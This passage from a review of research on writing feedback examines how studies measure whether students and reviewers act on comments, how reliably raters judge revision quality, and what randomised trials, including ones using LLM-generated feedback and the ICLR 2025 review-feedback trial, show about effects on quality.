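Nelson and Schunn used software like Microsoft Word's document comparison to list the differences between drafts, as did Wu and Schunn. Such a list may not divide the changes usefully. *Making Revisions Understandable* (2026), a review of this research, contrasts string matching, which highlights surface changes, with methods that align stretches of text by meaning. In the survey sentence above, string matching might mark several scattered words as changed, while a person would see two edits, one that says who answered the survey and one that corrects the grammar.

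Schemes that give each revised sentence a single label have trouble when one sentence contains several revisions with different purposes. *ArgRewrite V.2* (2022) describes a collection of student essays whose earlier version used one label per sentence pair. The new version also labels individual phrases for this reason. In one example, the writer opens a sentence with "While" (a change of word usage), changes its full stop to a comma (a correction of punctuation) and adds a new claim. If limited to one label, two careful raters could choose different ones.

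### How often raters agree

Kappa, which researchers also used to check the code-review labels, compares raters' agreement with what chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the invented example below, two raters decide whether a student implemented each of 100 comments, and then whether each of 100 edits improved the work.

| | Implemented? | Improved? |
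|---|---|---|
| Both raters say yes | 50 | 82 |
| Only the first says yes | 8 | 8 |
| Only the second says yes | 7 | 7 |
| Both say no | 35 | 3 |
| Observed agreement | 85% | 85% |
| Chance agreement | 51% | 81% |
| Kappa | 0.69 | 0.20 |

For the first question, the raters say yes 58 and 57 times. By chance, they would both say yes 33% of the time (0.58 × 0.57) and both say no 18% of the time (0.42 × 0.43), for a total of 51%. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51), or 0.69. For the second question, they say yes 90 and 89 times, so they would agree on 81% of the edits by chance. Their actual agreement of 85% is only 4 percentage points higher.

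Published studies show a similar gap. In *ARIES*, D'Arcy, Ross and colleagues (2023) linked reviewers' comments on computer science papers to the edits the papers' authors made in response. In *Annotation and Classification of Sentence-level Revision Improvement*, Afrin and Litman (2019) asked people to judge whether revised sentences in student essays were better than the originals.

| Study | What the raters labelled | Raters | Kappa |
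|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Schunn | whether the student planned to act | two research assistants | 0.92 |
| D'Arcy and colleagues | which edits answer a comment | two annotators, on 25 comments | 0.80 |
| Wu and Schunn | whether the student implemented the comment | two writing teachers | 0.76 |
| Nelson and Schunn | whether the student implemented the comment | trained coders | 0.69 |
| Afrin and Litman | whether the revised sentence is better | seven crowd workers | 0.20 |

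### Judging whether an edit helped

Afrin and Litman took 940 modified sentences from student essays and paid seven people online to label each one "Better" or "NotBetter". Under their guidelines, a sentence improves if it gives more information that strengthens the idea, offers more evidence, is more precise, is easier to read, or has correct grammar and spelling. The majority of labelers called 83.4% of the revisions better. Even among the 748 revisions on which at least five of the seven agreed, kappa was only 0.26.

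Part of this low agreement comes from the study's design, because the raters were crowd workers who saw each sentence without the rest of the essay. One student had added "Also" to the start of a sentence, and a rater who marked the revision as better had to assume that the sentence followed another point. Most of the labels were "Better", which also makes a high kappa hard to reach, as in the invented example.

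But the raters also disagreed about what good writing is. One revision took a sentence about how slow letters are and added that they might get lost on the way. Three raters preferred the new version and four didn't. One said the addition strengthened the idea, and another found the original clearer. Expert raters who see the whole essay don't necessarily agree much more. When Nelson and Schunn had two experts grade first drafts on a seven-point scale, their grades correlated at only 0.45.

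The gap between 0.76 and 0.20 therefore exaggerates how much harder "improved" is to label than "implemented", though "improved" probably is harder. To measure the difference properly, the same trained raters would have to apply both labels to the same edits.

Afrin and Litman's scheme could also make a critic look better than it is. The raters knew which sentence was the revision, which may have encouraged them to call it better. And "NotBetter" covers both harmful edits and edits that make no difference, so a critic whose comments make essays worse could score the same as one whose comments have no effect on quality.

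Later work by the same group gives raters a more concrete task. In *Annotation and Classification of Evidence and Reasoning Revisions in Argumentative Writing*, Afrin, Wang and colleagues (2021) had raters label how 10- to 12-year-olds had revised the evidence and reasoning in their essays. The paper reports that people can apply these labels reliably and that the labels correlate with an overall assessment of whether the essay improved in line with the feedback. *Predicting the Quality of Revisions in Argumentative Writing* (2023) then uses rules to decide from such labels whether a revision was successful. For instance, adding relevant evidence counts as a successful revision.

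This rule removes much of the disagreement about taste, but it also counts relevant evidence as a success even if the student misplaces or misunderstands it. The correlation with whole-essay improvement is therefore needed to justify the rule.

### Which comments students implement

Once coders have labelled the comments, researchers can look for what the implemented ones have in common. Nelson and Schunn tested ten features, including praise, explanations and whether the comment said where the problem was. Only offering a solution had a statistically significant association with implementation. Students implemented 58% of segments that offered one and 48% of those that didn't. This is weak evidence, because with ten independent tests there is about a 40% chance that at least one will reach significance by luck. According to Wu and Schunn, a 2016 study by Patchan, Schunn and Correnti used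 more sophisticated statistics and found no such effect.

Understanding made a larger difference, with students implementing 69% of comments when they understood the problem and 46% when they didn't. Nelson and Schunn treat understanding as a mediator, a step through which features of a comment affect what the student does. Students understood problems better when comments included a solution, a summary of the essay or the problem's location, although the link for solutions fell just short of significance. However, the researchers inferred understanding from remarks students wrote after submitting the second draft, and assumed a student had understood unless the student said otherwise. Students who had just fixed a problem may have been less likely to describe it as confusing.

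The two studies disagree about explanations. In Nelson and Schunn's data, students understood 62% of the problems that came with an explanation and 79% of those that didn't, and they were no more likely to implement a comment when it included an explanation. Wu and Schunn found that an explanation raised the odds of implementation by 81%. Their result deserves more weight because they analysed 2,233 comments, controlled for the quality of the first draft and the length of the comment, and reached a kappa of 0.80 when labelling explanations. Nelson and Schunn's coders reached only 0.55 for explanations of problems, and random labelling errors tend to hide a real association. The students and assignments also differed, so both results could be right.

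### Plans, actions and other causes

Wu and Schunn collected two measures of uptake for each comment. Before revising, students marked whether they would fix the problem or ignore the comment, which gives an acceptance rate. Afterwards, coders compared the drafts and marked a comment as implemented if any difference could relate to it. (Asking for plans doesn't seem to have changed much, since implementation rates with and without the planning tool were only 4 points apart.)

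Students were more likely to plan a fix when the comment contained a suggestion or a specific solution, but explanations predicted what they actually changed. Perhaps a ready-made solution makes a comment easy to agree to, while an explanation helps more once the student has to rewrite the passage. A critic tuned to get its comments accepted would learn to offer solutions and might neglect the explanations that help students carry them out.

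Students made a matching change 85% of the time when they planned to fix a problem, and still made one 43% of the time when they planned to ignore the comment. In the latter case, some students probably changed their minds. Others may have fixed the problem because another of their four reviewers had raised it, or rewritten the passage for their own reasons. The coders can't distinguish these cases because they judge only whether an edit fits the comment.

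Some of the edits behind the 85% could also have other causes. If 43% of those comments would have had a matching edit anyway, the comments account for only 42 of the 85 percentage points. The true share could be lower, because students are more willing to accept comments about problems they have already noticed, or higher, if many students came to accept comments they had planned to ignore.

In the essay about school hours, the correction of "they was" has the same weakness, because the student's word processor may have underlined the error. The added words about early classes hurting learning match no comment, although the complaint about the bus sentence may have prompted the student to look for other unsupported claims.

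Wingard and Geosits (2014), in *Effective Comments and Revisions in Student Writing from WAC Courses*, sorted comments and revisions separately into surface and substantive, without matching individual comments to revisions, then compared averages for nine college courses. Courses with more substantive comments had more substantive revisions (a correlation of 0.684). But papers in a political science course averaged 2.6 substantive comments and 16.1 substantive revisions. Even if each comment prompted several edits, many of the revisions probably had other sources, such as class discussion or the students' own rereading.

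Raters can also miss real effects. Suppose the student never says in the paragraph how much later school should start, but the essay's revised conclusion proposes nine o'clock. A rater who reads only the paragraph would wrongly mark the question as ignored. D'Arcy and colleagues found that reviewer comments that led to edits in a paper's text led to an average of 2.1 edits each.

They also found that many comments lead to no change in the paper. Authors addressed 78% of the 196 comments in the study: 43% with edits to the text, 7% with changes that the text-extraction software missed, such as a new version of a figure, and 28% only in their reply to the reviewer. The uptake rate is therefore 78%, 50% or 43%, depending on whether a written reply counts and whether the coder can see changes outside the extracted text. An author may also add a sentence explaining why the reviewer is wrong. That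 edit responds to the comment and may improve the paper, but a scheme with only "implemented" and "not implemented" has no category that fits it.

### Matching comments to edits automatically

Coding by hand is slow. D'Arcy and colleagues estimate that each review takes an expert about 30 minutes. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Double-Edged Sword or Sharp Tool?*, automated the matching so that they could measure uptake in 57,954 school essays, half first drafts and half revisions. Their software first picks out sentences in the revision that differ enough from every sentence in the draft. It then turns each suggestion and each changed sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculates how similar each suggestion is to each changed sentence. A suggestion's score is a weighted average of these similarities, with most of the weight on the closest match. The software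 counts the suggestion as adopted if the score is above 0.5.

If a suggestion has a similarity of 0.6 to one changed sentence and 0.2 to another, the first gets about 98% of the weight. The score is 0.59, so the suggestion counts as adopted.

However, a sentence can resemble a suggestion without carrying it out. Almost any substantial rewrite of the bus sentence would resemble the comment about buses, including the student's useless one. The method might miss the correction of "they was", because a comment about grammar has little in common with a sentence about tired students. If the student had cut the bus sentence, as the comment allowed, the revision would contain no sentence to match. The method may still show broad patterns across thousands of essays, but it is unreliable for any one suggestion.

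D'Arcy and colleagues tested how well software can find the edits that answer a comment. GPT-4, the best system they tried, reached an F1 score of 27 out of 100 when it had to choose from all the edits to a paper. A human expert with the same information reached 71. A simple method based on shared wording between the author's reply and the edit was right in 46 of the 50 cases they checked, but it found only 2% of the matches people had identified.

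Newer models still do poorly on a related task. *AutoSupervision* (Li, Jung and colleagues, 2026) gave models the reviewers' concerns, the authors' responses and the revised manuscripts of papers published in *Nature Communications*. For each of 8,790 concerns, the model had to determine whether the authors had resolved it and point to the evidence. The best verification score was 0.501 out of 1, from Claude Opus 4.8. Models did better at finding the passages that dealt with a concern, scoring up to 0.719. One difficulty is that authors may overstate their revisions in their responses.

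The score of 0.501 is an average of three F1 scores, two of which give rare labels as much weight as common ones, so it doesn't mean that the model got half of its verdicts wrong. A model, GPT-5.5, also wrote the reference answers, though it could see the reviewers' later replies. The models under test had neither those replies nor the earlier draft, so they couldn't compare the two versions directly. Li and colleagues trained a small model on the task, and its score rose from 0.376 to 0.490, nearly matching the best large model. This suggests that part of the difficulty is learning the benchmark's boundaries between labels.

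Sun and colleagues reported high accuracy for code comments, but their task was easier because a code comment usually points to particular lines and the judge could see both versions of the file.

Another approach is to review the revised paper and see which issues recur. *LLM-REVal* (2025) did this with 22 papers written by language models. GPT-5 found 133 issues that appeared in both rounds of review and 117 that appeared only in the first. The second review can miss an issue that the revision left unresolved, so two authors checked whether the revision had dealt with each of the 117. Of the 133 recurring issues, 56 required work such as new experiments or charts, which rewording could not supply. Counting those as failures of uptake would penalise a critic for requesting work that the reviser could not do.

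## Classroom studies that compare implementation with revision quality

Researchers who code both implementation and improvement for the same comments can check directly whether uptake is related to quality gain. Patchan, Schunn and Correnti (2016) did this for several thousand comments that students wrote on each other's papers. Other classroom researchers have recorded implementation but compared it with other measures, such as a rater's prediction of each comment's effect or the grade on the student's next essay.

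### Features that raise one and lower the other

Patchan, Schunn and Correnti's data cover more than 7,500 comments from 351 reviewers to 189 authors. Coders marked whether each comment contained praise, described a problem, suggested a solution or pointed to a specific place in the text. They classified each comment's focus as "low prose" (matters such as grammar and spelling), "high prose" (clarity and the flow of ideas) or "substance" (content, such as a missing argument). They also coded whether the author had implemented the comment and how good the revision was.

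These 7,500 comments are not independent, because some authors implement nearly everything and some reviewers are more persuasive than others. A few unusual people could therefore make a feature look effective. To account for this, Patchan and colleagues used a cross-classified model, which gives each author and each reviewer their own baseline, then estimates how much a feature changes the odds of a yes-or-no outcome. "Cross-classified" means that the groups overlap, since one author hears from several reviewers and one reviewer can write to several authors.

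Students were more likely to implement a comment if it pointed to a specific place in the paper, but the resulting revision was less likely to improve the paper. They were less likely to implement high-prose comments, which address clarity and flow, but more likely to improve the paper when they did. Implementing comments on substance also made an improvement more likely. A critic tuned for uptake would therefore learn to attach its comments to particular sentences and to say little about clarity and flow.

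Perhaps a comment on the third paragraph leads the student to change only that paragraph, even if the same problem runs through the whole essay. Comments that give a location may also tend to concern smaller problems, although the researchers coded focus separately, which should remove part of that difference.

Critics may still be right to give locations, because the number of improvements depends on both how many comments students implement and how often those edits help. When a location raises the implementation rate but lowers the success rate, the total can rise or fall, and the invented figures below show a case of each.

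| | No location | Location, case 1 | Location, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implemented, out of 100 comments | 50 | 70 | 60 |
| Share of those edits that improve the paper | 70% | 60% | 50% |
| Improvements | 35 | 42 | 30 |

The success rates may also differ because different students implement each kind of comment. A student has to find the problem before implementing a comment that gives no location, and students who can find it may also be better at fixing it. A location lets other students act on the comment, and their weaker edits lower the average. In that case, adding a location would not harm any student's revision, even though located comments have the lower success rate.

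Students were also less likely to implement comments that offered a solution, the opposite of what Nelson and Schunn found. Later papers have not always cited this result correctly. Wu and Schunn, in *When peers agree, do students listen?* (2020), list it once among studies in which suggestions were associated with more implementation and once among those that found no effect. They also report that in the same data, students who received more comments overall implemented a smaller share of them, while those who received more critical comments implemented a larger share.

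### Whether students choose the better comments

*When peers agree, do students listen?* studied 107 students at six American high schools who wrote an essay analysing the rhetoric of a set passage. Each student received anonymous comments from four classmates and then revised. Two writing experts rated every comment by how following it would affect the essay. A high-quality comment would raise the essay's score on the grading scale, and a medium-quality one would improve the essay without changing its score. A low-quality comment would have no effect, do harm, or do some of each. The main analysis covers 1,582 comments on high-level matters such as the thesis, evidence and organisation.

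Students implemented 61% of these comments. After adjusting for features of the comment and the writer, the odds of implementation were 1.68 times as high for good comments (high or medium quality) as for low-quality ones. Odds are the chance that a comment is implemented divided by the chance that it isn't, so if a low-quality comment had a 50% chance, an otherwise similar good comment would have a 63% chance.

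Repetition had a larger effect. Going from one mention of a topic to two multiplied the odds of implementation by 2.14, and so did going from two to three or more. That would raise a 50% chance to 68% after one step and 82% after two. Wu and Schunn describe students as 2.14 times as likely to implement repeated comments, which can't be literally right because it would turn a 50% chance into 107%. Repetition helped low-quality comments about as much as good ones.

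The effect of quality looks smaller in percentages. Calculating back from the published correlation of 0.13 gives implementation rates of about 65% for good comments and 51% for low-quality ones. Good comments made up 71% of what students received and about 76% of what they implemented, so the students' choices raised the share of good comments only slightly.

The researchers examined the 143 cases in which a student implemented a low-quality comment on a topic that had come up more than once. In 104 of them, the comment overlapped with a good one. For example, two reviewers told one student to write better paragraph openings. One proposed starting the paragraph on sarcasm with "to excitingly start off", and the other proposed a full sentence saying that the passage's author uses sarcasm to make his argument. The student copied the full sentence almost word for word. Coders marked both comments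 as implemented because the edit could have been a response to either, even though it came from the better one.

In the other 39 cases, every comment on the topic was of low quality. Two reviewers told a student that the essay had no real thesis, which the experts judged incorrect. The student rewrote the thesis, but nobody scored whether the new one was worse. Such clear errors were rare. Among all the low-quality comments in the study, including those on language, experts rated 52 as incorrect and 365 as a mix of good and bad advice. A sensible student could have used only the good part of the mixed comments.

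Some features of the comments affected quality and uptake differently, as locations did in the 2016 study. Comments that explicitly named a problem were slightly lower in quality on average, but had 1.45 times the odds of implementation. General suggestions for revision were slightly higher in quality, but were not significantly more or less likely to be implemented. Each spelling mistake in a comment cut the odds of implementation by about 14%, although a misspelled comment can still be sound.

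These findings concern the quality of the advice, since the experts forecast what a comment would do if the student followed it, and nobody graded the students' actual edits. A student could pick the best comment and carry it out badly. The forecast is still useful for comparing critics, because a weak reviser doesn't count against the critic, but it can't replace a measured gain in quality.

The most valuable comments may be the hardest to act on. In two classes of Chinese graduate students who reviewed each other's English essays, raters scored 5,606 comments from 0 to 3 each for accuracy and for how much they could improve the essay. Students implemented 18% of the comments with a total of 0 to 2, over 60% of those with 3 or 4, and 48% of those with 5 or 6. A top score usually required a comment on the content or structure of the whole essay, which takes much more work to address than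 a wrong verb. Ranking critics by uptake rate would therefore place one whose comments all scored 3 or 4 above one whose comments all scored 5 or 6.

### Understanding and agreement

In *From feedback to revisions* (2020), Wu and Schunn studied how students reacted to comments before revising. The 185 students, from two American high schools, rated how helpful each review was and explained their ratings in writing. Coders used these explanations to judge whether the student understood and agreed with each comment.

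Understanding and agreement both strongly predicted implementation. The odds of implementation were 3.8 times as high when students understood the problem as when they didn't, and 3.6 times as high when they agreed that it was a problem. For comments that proposed a remedy, the odds ratios were 2.7 for understanding the remedy and 4.4 for agreeing with it. This supports using what revisers say as a rough guide to what they will do, at least for high-level comments, since the researchers left out low-level ones.

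The coders recorded understanding and agreement unless the student explicitly said otherwise, so 93% of the comments about problems count as understood and 92% as agreed with. The large odds ratios come from the few comments that students openly questioned. They can't explain much of the variation among the rest, where a student who wrote "thanks, I'll fix it" may have meant it or just been polite.

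Several features of comments had a detectable effect on either students' reactions or their revisions, but not both. Adding praise to a criticism raised the odds that students agreed with the problem by 64%, but didn't make them more likely to implement the comment. Explaining the problem raised the odds of implementation by 78%, but had no detectable effect on whether students understood or agreed. Offering a specific solution improved understanding but had no measurable effect on implementation. The estimate for understanding is so imprecise that the true effect could be close to zero.

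Among comments that described a problem without proposing a remedy, hedging with words such as "maybe" cut the odds of implementation by 38%. The study did not measure whether the hedged comments were less reliable. Students were right to discount them if they were. Otherwise, judging reviewers by uptake penalises them for admitting doubt.

The study has no measure of revision quality either, but Wu and Schunn describe a 2018 study by Huisman and colleagues that measured how much essays improved from first draft to final draft. Students' opinions of the feedback, including how willing they were to improve their work because of it, did not correlate significantly with that improvement. Wu and Schunn suggest that the study may have been too small to detect an indirect effect. That could be right, but one would also expect this result if agreeable comments often lead to edits of little value.

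### Implementation and the next essay

A teacher may care more about whether a student's next essay is better than about the revised one. In *The Effects of Providing and Receiving Peer Feedback on Writing Performance* (Wu and Schunn, 2021), 185 students wrote an essay, exchanged comments and revised it, then wrote a second essay on a different passage about a week later. Two experts graded the first draft of each essay on a seven-point scale. Judging by the numbers of students and comments, these are the same students as in *From feedback to revisions*, so the two papers are not independent evidence. Schunn co-invented Peerceptiv, the online system that distributed the essays and collected the comments.

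The researchers counted how many comments each student implemented and how many revisions the student made for any reason, but they didn't grade the revised version of the first essay. The study can therefore show whether students who implemented more comments wrote a better second essay, given their score on the first, but not whether implementing the comments improved the first essay.

Only the number of revisions, not the number of implemented comments, was a statistically significant predictor of the second essay's score. For high-level writing, students who made one standard deviation more revisions scored 0.18 standard deviations higher, compared with 0.15 for implemented comments. This small difference is weak evidence that revisions predict scores better. The difference was larger for language and conventions (0.19 against −0.03), although coders had to leave out many comments on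 language because they were too vague to trace.

The analysis also makes it hard to detect an effect of implementation. It controls for the total number of revisions, which includes those made in response to comments, so it tests whether a revision that answers a comment teaches more than one the student thought of alone. Even if there is no difference, comments could still be very useful if they prompt revisions that students would not otherwise have made and those revisions teach as much as any other. There is some evidence of this for low-level writing, since students who received more comments made more revisions, and those who made more revisions did better on the second essay.

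Wu and Schunn conclude that teachers should encourage students to revise beyond the comments they receive, which is sensible advice. A comment may itself prompt some of these further revisions, but an uptake rate doesn't include them.

Second essays were better on average than first ones, by about a third of a standard deviation for high-level writing. By then students had written, reviewed, discussed sample essays in class and revised. No comparison group did all this without receiving comments, so the gain can't be attributed to the comments alone. Writing comments for others may also have contributed. Students who wrote more high-level comments did better on the second essay, and Wu and Schunn cite a 2011 study by Cho and Cho in which writing comments improved the quality of revised drafts but receiving them did little.

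### Why these studies cannot settle cause

In these classrooms, students with better first drafts implemented less of the feedback they received. This counts against the concern that uptake looks more useful than it is because good writers both implement more comments and produce better work. In *From feedback to revisions*, each extra point on the draft's average score from classmates nearly halved the odds of implementing a comment about a problem (an odds ratio of 0.55). In the 2021 study, each extra point from the expert graders went with 31% fewer high-level implementations, even after adjusting for the number of comments received. Students who are told that their draft is good may see little reason to change it. They may also be better at spotting bad advice.

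How this biases a comparison depends on the measure of quality. Suppose comments have no effect at all, and two students improve only through their own rereading:

| | Weaker first draft | Stronger first draft |
|---|---|---|
| Comments implemented | 70% | 40% |
| Score of the first draft | 3.0 | 5.5 |
| Score of the revision | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Raw gain | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Comparing uptake with the final score would make implementing comments look harmful, because the student who implemented more ended with the lower score. Comparing uptake with the raw gain would make it look helpful, because weaker drafts have more room to improve. Wu and Schunn adjust for the first draft's score, which helps with both errors but can't remove differences that the score misses, such as how much time a student had that week.

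Diligence is probably the most important of these. In the 2021 study, students who wrote more high-level comments for their classmates were more likely to implement at least one such comment themselves, and they also wrote better second essays. Wu and Schunn plausibly suggest that students learn by reviewing, but conscientious students would probably write more comments, act on more of them and do better on the next assignment even if reviewing taught them nothing.

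The comments also depend on the draft. Peerceptiv assigned reviewers to essays at random, but the reviewers wrote about the problems they saw. Three classmates are more likely to mention the same problem if it is glaring, and the student might well have fixed a glaring problem without help. The odds ratio of 2.14 for repetition therefore combines the persuasive effect of hearing a comment again with the effect of the problem being obvious. The researchers adjusted for the comment's quality, but this may not account for obviousness, because a problem can be obvious without being important.

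The random assignment of reviewers could still help separate the two. Some students are assigned reviewers who habitually give locations or write many comments, and those habits can be measured from the same reviewers' comments on other essays. Comparing students by their assigned reviewers' habits would remove much of the confounding with the students' own ability and effort. Wu and Schunn's analyses don't do this, and 185 students may be too few for it to work well.

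None of these studies had a group that revised without comments, but one small study gives some indication of what students would have fixed anyway. Wu and Schunn report that Gao, Schunn and Yu (2019) counted how often students repaired problems in the same draft that no reviewer, one reviewer or several reviewers had mentioned. Students repaired problems that one reviewer had mentioned no more often than problems nobody had mentioned, and they most often repaired problems mentioned more than four times. The estimates are imprecise because there were only 21 students and heavily repeated comments were rare. If the finding held in a larger group, many comments made by only one reviewer and counted as implemented would have made no difference to what the student did. To measure that difference for a whole critique, researchers have to choose at random which students receive one.

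## Randomised trials and the no-feedback control

Randomly assigning who receives a critique should split diligent students and weak drafts evenly between the groups, so a later difference in quality comes from either the critique or chance. The students who receive no critique must still revise, because otherwise the measured effect of the critique would include improvements that students make just by rereading their work.

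In *Enhancing university level English proficiency with generative AI* (Chan, Lo and Wong, 2024), first-year students in Hong Kong had 30 minutes to write an essay on whether to ban tablets and smartphones for children under five. They then got an email asking them to improve it, which for one group included feedback from GPT-3.5. Both groups had 5 minutes to prepare and 20 minutes to revise. Scores rose by 7.6 marks with feedback and 4.5 marks without it. The gain attributable to the feedback was therefore 3.1 marks, and the other 59% of the 7.6-mark gain would probably have happened without it.

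The control group also corrects for differences in marking. Different instructors marked the drafts and the revisions, so if those marking the revisions were more generous, scores would have risen even for essays that hadn't improved. That would affect both groups, so subtracting the control group's gain from the feedback group's removes it.

Chan and colleagues report 918 students, but their analysis seems to cover only 97 per group. Their t-tests have 192 degrees of freedom, which means 194 students, and every group average they publish is a whole number divided by 97. The methods and results don't explain what happened to the other students. Random assignment keeps the groups comparable only if the reason for leaving them out had nothing to do with their scores.

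### What each control group can answer

Suppose drafts score 50 on average, and revisions with an AI critique score 58. The gain that researchers report for the critic depends on what they give the control group:

| The control group receives | Its final score | Gain credited to the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and doesn't revise | 50 | 8 |
| An instruction to revise | 54 | 4 |
| General advice, the same for everyone | 56 | 2 |
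| A teacher's comments | 59 | −1 |

These invented figures describe a single critic. The first comparison isn't useful because it includes the reviser's own work. An instruction to revise is the right control if people would otherwise get no feedback. A school deciding whether to replace a teacher's comments needs those comments as the control. Even a critic that scores a point lower than the teacher may still be worth having for students whose teachers have no time to comment.

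Comparing a critique with general advice tests whether it matters that the critique is about the particular draft. A critique might help only because it gives people a reason to take the revision seriously. Because their students' essays didn't count towards a grade, Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the content of the feedback may not have been particularly helpful and that its whole effect may have come through motivation and engagement. A third group given general advice would have helped to separate the effect of the content from the effect of motivation and engagement.

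*Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 trial by Kinder and colleagues that used this kind of control. In the trial, 269 trainee teachers in Germany judged a fictitious teacher's recommendation for a pupil and justified their decision. Half received GPT-4's feedback on their answer, and the other half all received the same text by an expert. The comparison was demanding because the expert's text gave the correct decision and several ways to justify it. On a second case, the trainees who had received GPT-4's feedback wrote slightly better justifications, but their decisions were no more accurate.

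### AI feedback against an instruction to revise

Meyer, Jansen and colleagues (2024) reported in *Using LLMs to bring evidence-based feedback into the classroom* that there was no randomised evidence on feedback from large language models when they ran their trial. They had 459 secondary-school students write an argumentative essay in English, a foreign language for them. One group revised with feedback from GPT-3.5, and the other received only a general instruction to revise. An automated scorer trained on expert-rated essays graded the results.

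Revisions made with feedback were better than those made without it, by d = 0.19. Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary. At d = 0.19, the average student in the feedback group would score higher than about 58% of the control group.

Students' opinions of the feedback were much more favourable than its effect on their essays. They rated it as more useful than the control group rated the general instruction, by d = 1.19. A developer who relied on these ratings would think the critic far more effective than it was. (The comparison was easy to win, since an instruction to revise contains nothing that a student could find useful.)

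Chan and colleagues found a larger effect with the same model. The effect was 3.1 marks, or about 0.43 standard deviations of the gain in marks. The students, tasks and graders differed, and gains can vary more or less than final scores depending on how closely draft and revision scores correlate, so the larger effect doesn't mean that GPT-3.5 was more helpful in Hong Kong.

Trials in programming courses have used a stronger control than no feedback, because a student whose program fails to compile always gets an error message. Chen and colleagues describe a trial by Zhou and colleagues (2025) with 257 beginners at a European university. Everyone saw the standard messages, and half also saw explanations by GPT-4. Students who saw the explanations scored slightly higher on their last submissions and were less likely to run over a time limit or get stuck repeating the same failed attempts.

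### Better revisions and later work

All these trials test whether a critique improves the work it is about. Teachers also want to know whether it improves the student's next piece, and a good revision is poor evidence of that.

In Truscott and Hsu's *Error correction, revision, and learning* (2008), language learners wrote a story in class and revised it in the next class. Half worked from a copy with their errors underlined, and the other half revised without help. The group with underlining corrected significantly more errors. A week later, everyone wrote a new story, and the two groups' error rates had changed by virtually the same amount since the first story. The underlining had helped students find errors in the text they were revising, but it had not made them less likely to make errors in a new one.

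A critic could therefore have high uptake and produce a real gain in quality, and still teach nothing. That matters in a classroom, but not when the aim is to fix software or a model's answer.

Results from other trials of error correction differ on how general this is. Liu (2008), in *The Effects of Error Feedback in Second Language Writing*, likewise found that direct feedback reduced errors in the immediate draft but not in a different paper. *Evidence on the effectiveness of comprehensive error correction in second language writing* (2012) reports that gains did carry over to new texts, in a trial with 268 pupils at Dutch secondary schools. Some pupils received corrections of every error, and others received codes marking where the errors were. Both groups wrote more accurately than the controls, both when revising and in new texts one and four weeks later.

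*The effectiveness of comprehensive corrective feedback in improving L2 written accuracy* (Van Beuningen, De Jong and colleagues, 2019) describes the Dutch trial, which had an unusually good design. The researchers randomised pupils within each class and used two control groups. One group revised without feedback, and the other wrote an additional text instead of revising. The researchers included the second group to answer Truscott's objection that pupils would learn more from practice than from studying corrections. The feedback groups did better than both control groups.

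The kind of critique may explain part of the disagreement. An underline shows that something is wrong but not what, and Truscott and Hsu limit their conclusion to this kind of feedback. In the Dutch trial, only full corrections improved grammar in new texts. But the kind of critique doesn't explain Liu's result, since direct feedback didn't carry over in that study. The pupils in the Dutch trial also heard and read the language all day, which gave them many chances to use what they had learned.

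Newer trials of AI feedback have similarly mixed results. Zhou and colleagues switched off GPT-4's explanations for the second half of each module, and almost all the benefits disappeared. In a trial by Pankiewicz and Baker (2025), which Chen and colleagues also describe, 81% of the students who received a model's feedback on compiler errors rated it very or extremely useful. On a later test without the feedback, the students who had received it finished faster than the control group (27 minutes against 33) but scored no higher.

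Meyer and colleagues' students also wrote a second essay on a new topic. According to Chen and colleagues, those who had received feedback did better by d = 0.13, with a p-value of 0.259. The p-value implies a margin of error of about 0.23 in either direction, so the true effect could be anywhere from slightly negative to almost twice the 0.19 measured on the revision. The result therefore doesn't prove that the benefit vanished.

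### The trial on ICLR reviews

The largest of the trials, *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, covers 44,831 peer reviews of 11,553 papers for ICLR 2025. The critic was a system of five language model steps built on Claude Sonnet 3.5. It commented on vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. About an hour after a reviewer submitted a review, the system posted comments that only the reviewer and the programme chairs could see. The reviewer could then edit the review or ignore the comments.

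The researchers randomly split the papers into three groups, in which the system commented on none, half or all of each paper's reviews. The control reviewers could edit their reviews, but nobody suggested that they should. The trial therefore measures the combined effect of the comments and of a message that draws a reviewer back to a finished review. The conference could have separated the two effects by sending the control group a plain reminder to check their reviews.

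Reviewers updated 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback and 9.4% of the control reviews, a difference of 17 percentage points. This comparison isn't fully random. Of the 22,467 reviews selected for feedback, 3,521 (15.7%) received none, mostly because the system rated them good enough. (The paper's figure of 7.9% is a share of all reviews.) The difference between the groups as originally assigned is 13 points if reviewers updated none of those 3,521, and 14.5 points if they updated them at the control rate.

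The only figure on review length in the paper's abstract is that reviewers who updated after feedback added 80 words on average. This is a raw gain among people who chose to revise. In the randomised comparison, reviews selected for feedback grew by 21 words and control reviews by 7, a difference of 14 words. If the control group's growth came entirely from the 9.4% who updated, those reviewers added about 74 words each without feedback.

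Two researchers, who did not know which version was which, preferred the updated review to the original in 89% of 100 pairs. These pairs came only from reviewers who had received three or four comments and incorporated more than 60% of them. Each pair compared a review with its own first version, and nobody compared the final reviews of the two groups, so the 89% is again a raw gain. The judges may also have favoured the longer version, since the paper cites evidence that length strongly biases people who evaluate peer reviews.

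The trial thus randomised tens of thousands of reviews but has no randomised measure of their quality. Researchers could get one without a new experiment by drawing a few hundred final reviews from each group and having people grade them without knowing which group they came from.

In the randomised comparison, authors wrote longer replies to reviews in the feedback group (855 words against 807), and reviewers' answers to those replies were also slightly longer (116 against 110). The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one selected review and 30.8% of papers with none, but the difference was not significant. The acceptance rate is a poor measure of decision quality, because better reviews could lead a conference to accept different papers without accepting more of them.

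Reviewers incorporated 12,222 of the system's 69,836 suggestions, but the average review selected for feedback grew by only 14 words more than the average control review. This difference can't be worked out from the uptake count alone.

### AI suggestions for teaching assistants

*AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* reports a trial in which the control group received human feedback. In early 2025, 354 students in an introductory economics course at the University of Michigan wrote a draft and a revision for each of two assignments, 1,366 essays in total. Eleven teaching assistants commented on the drafts. For half of the work, they used FeedbackWriter, a tool in which GPT-4o checks an essay against each item of the grading rubric, highlights the relevant sentences and drafts a comment. The assistants could insert the comment, edit it or ignore it. For the other half, they had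 the same rubric, a nearly identical interface and stock comments from earlier semesters, but no AI suggestions.

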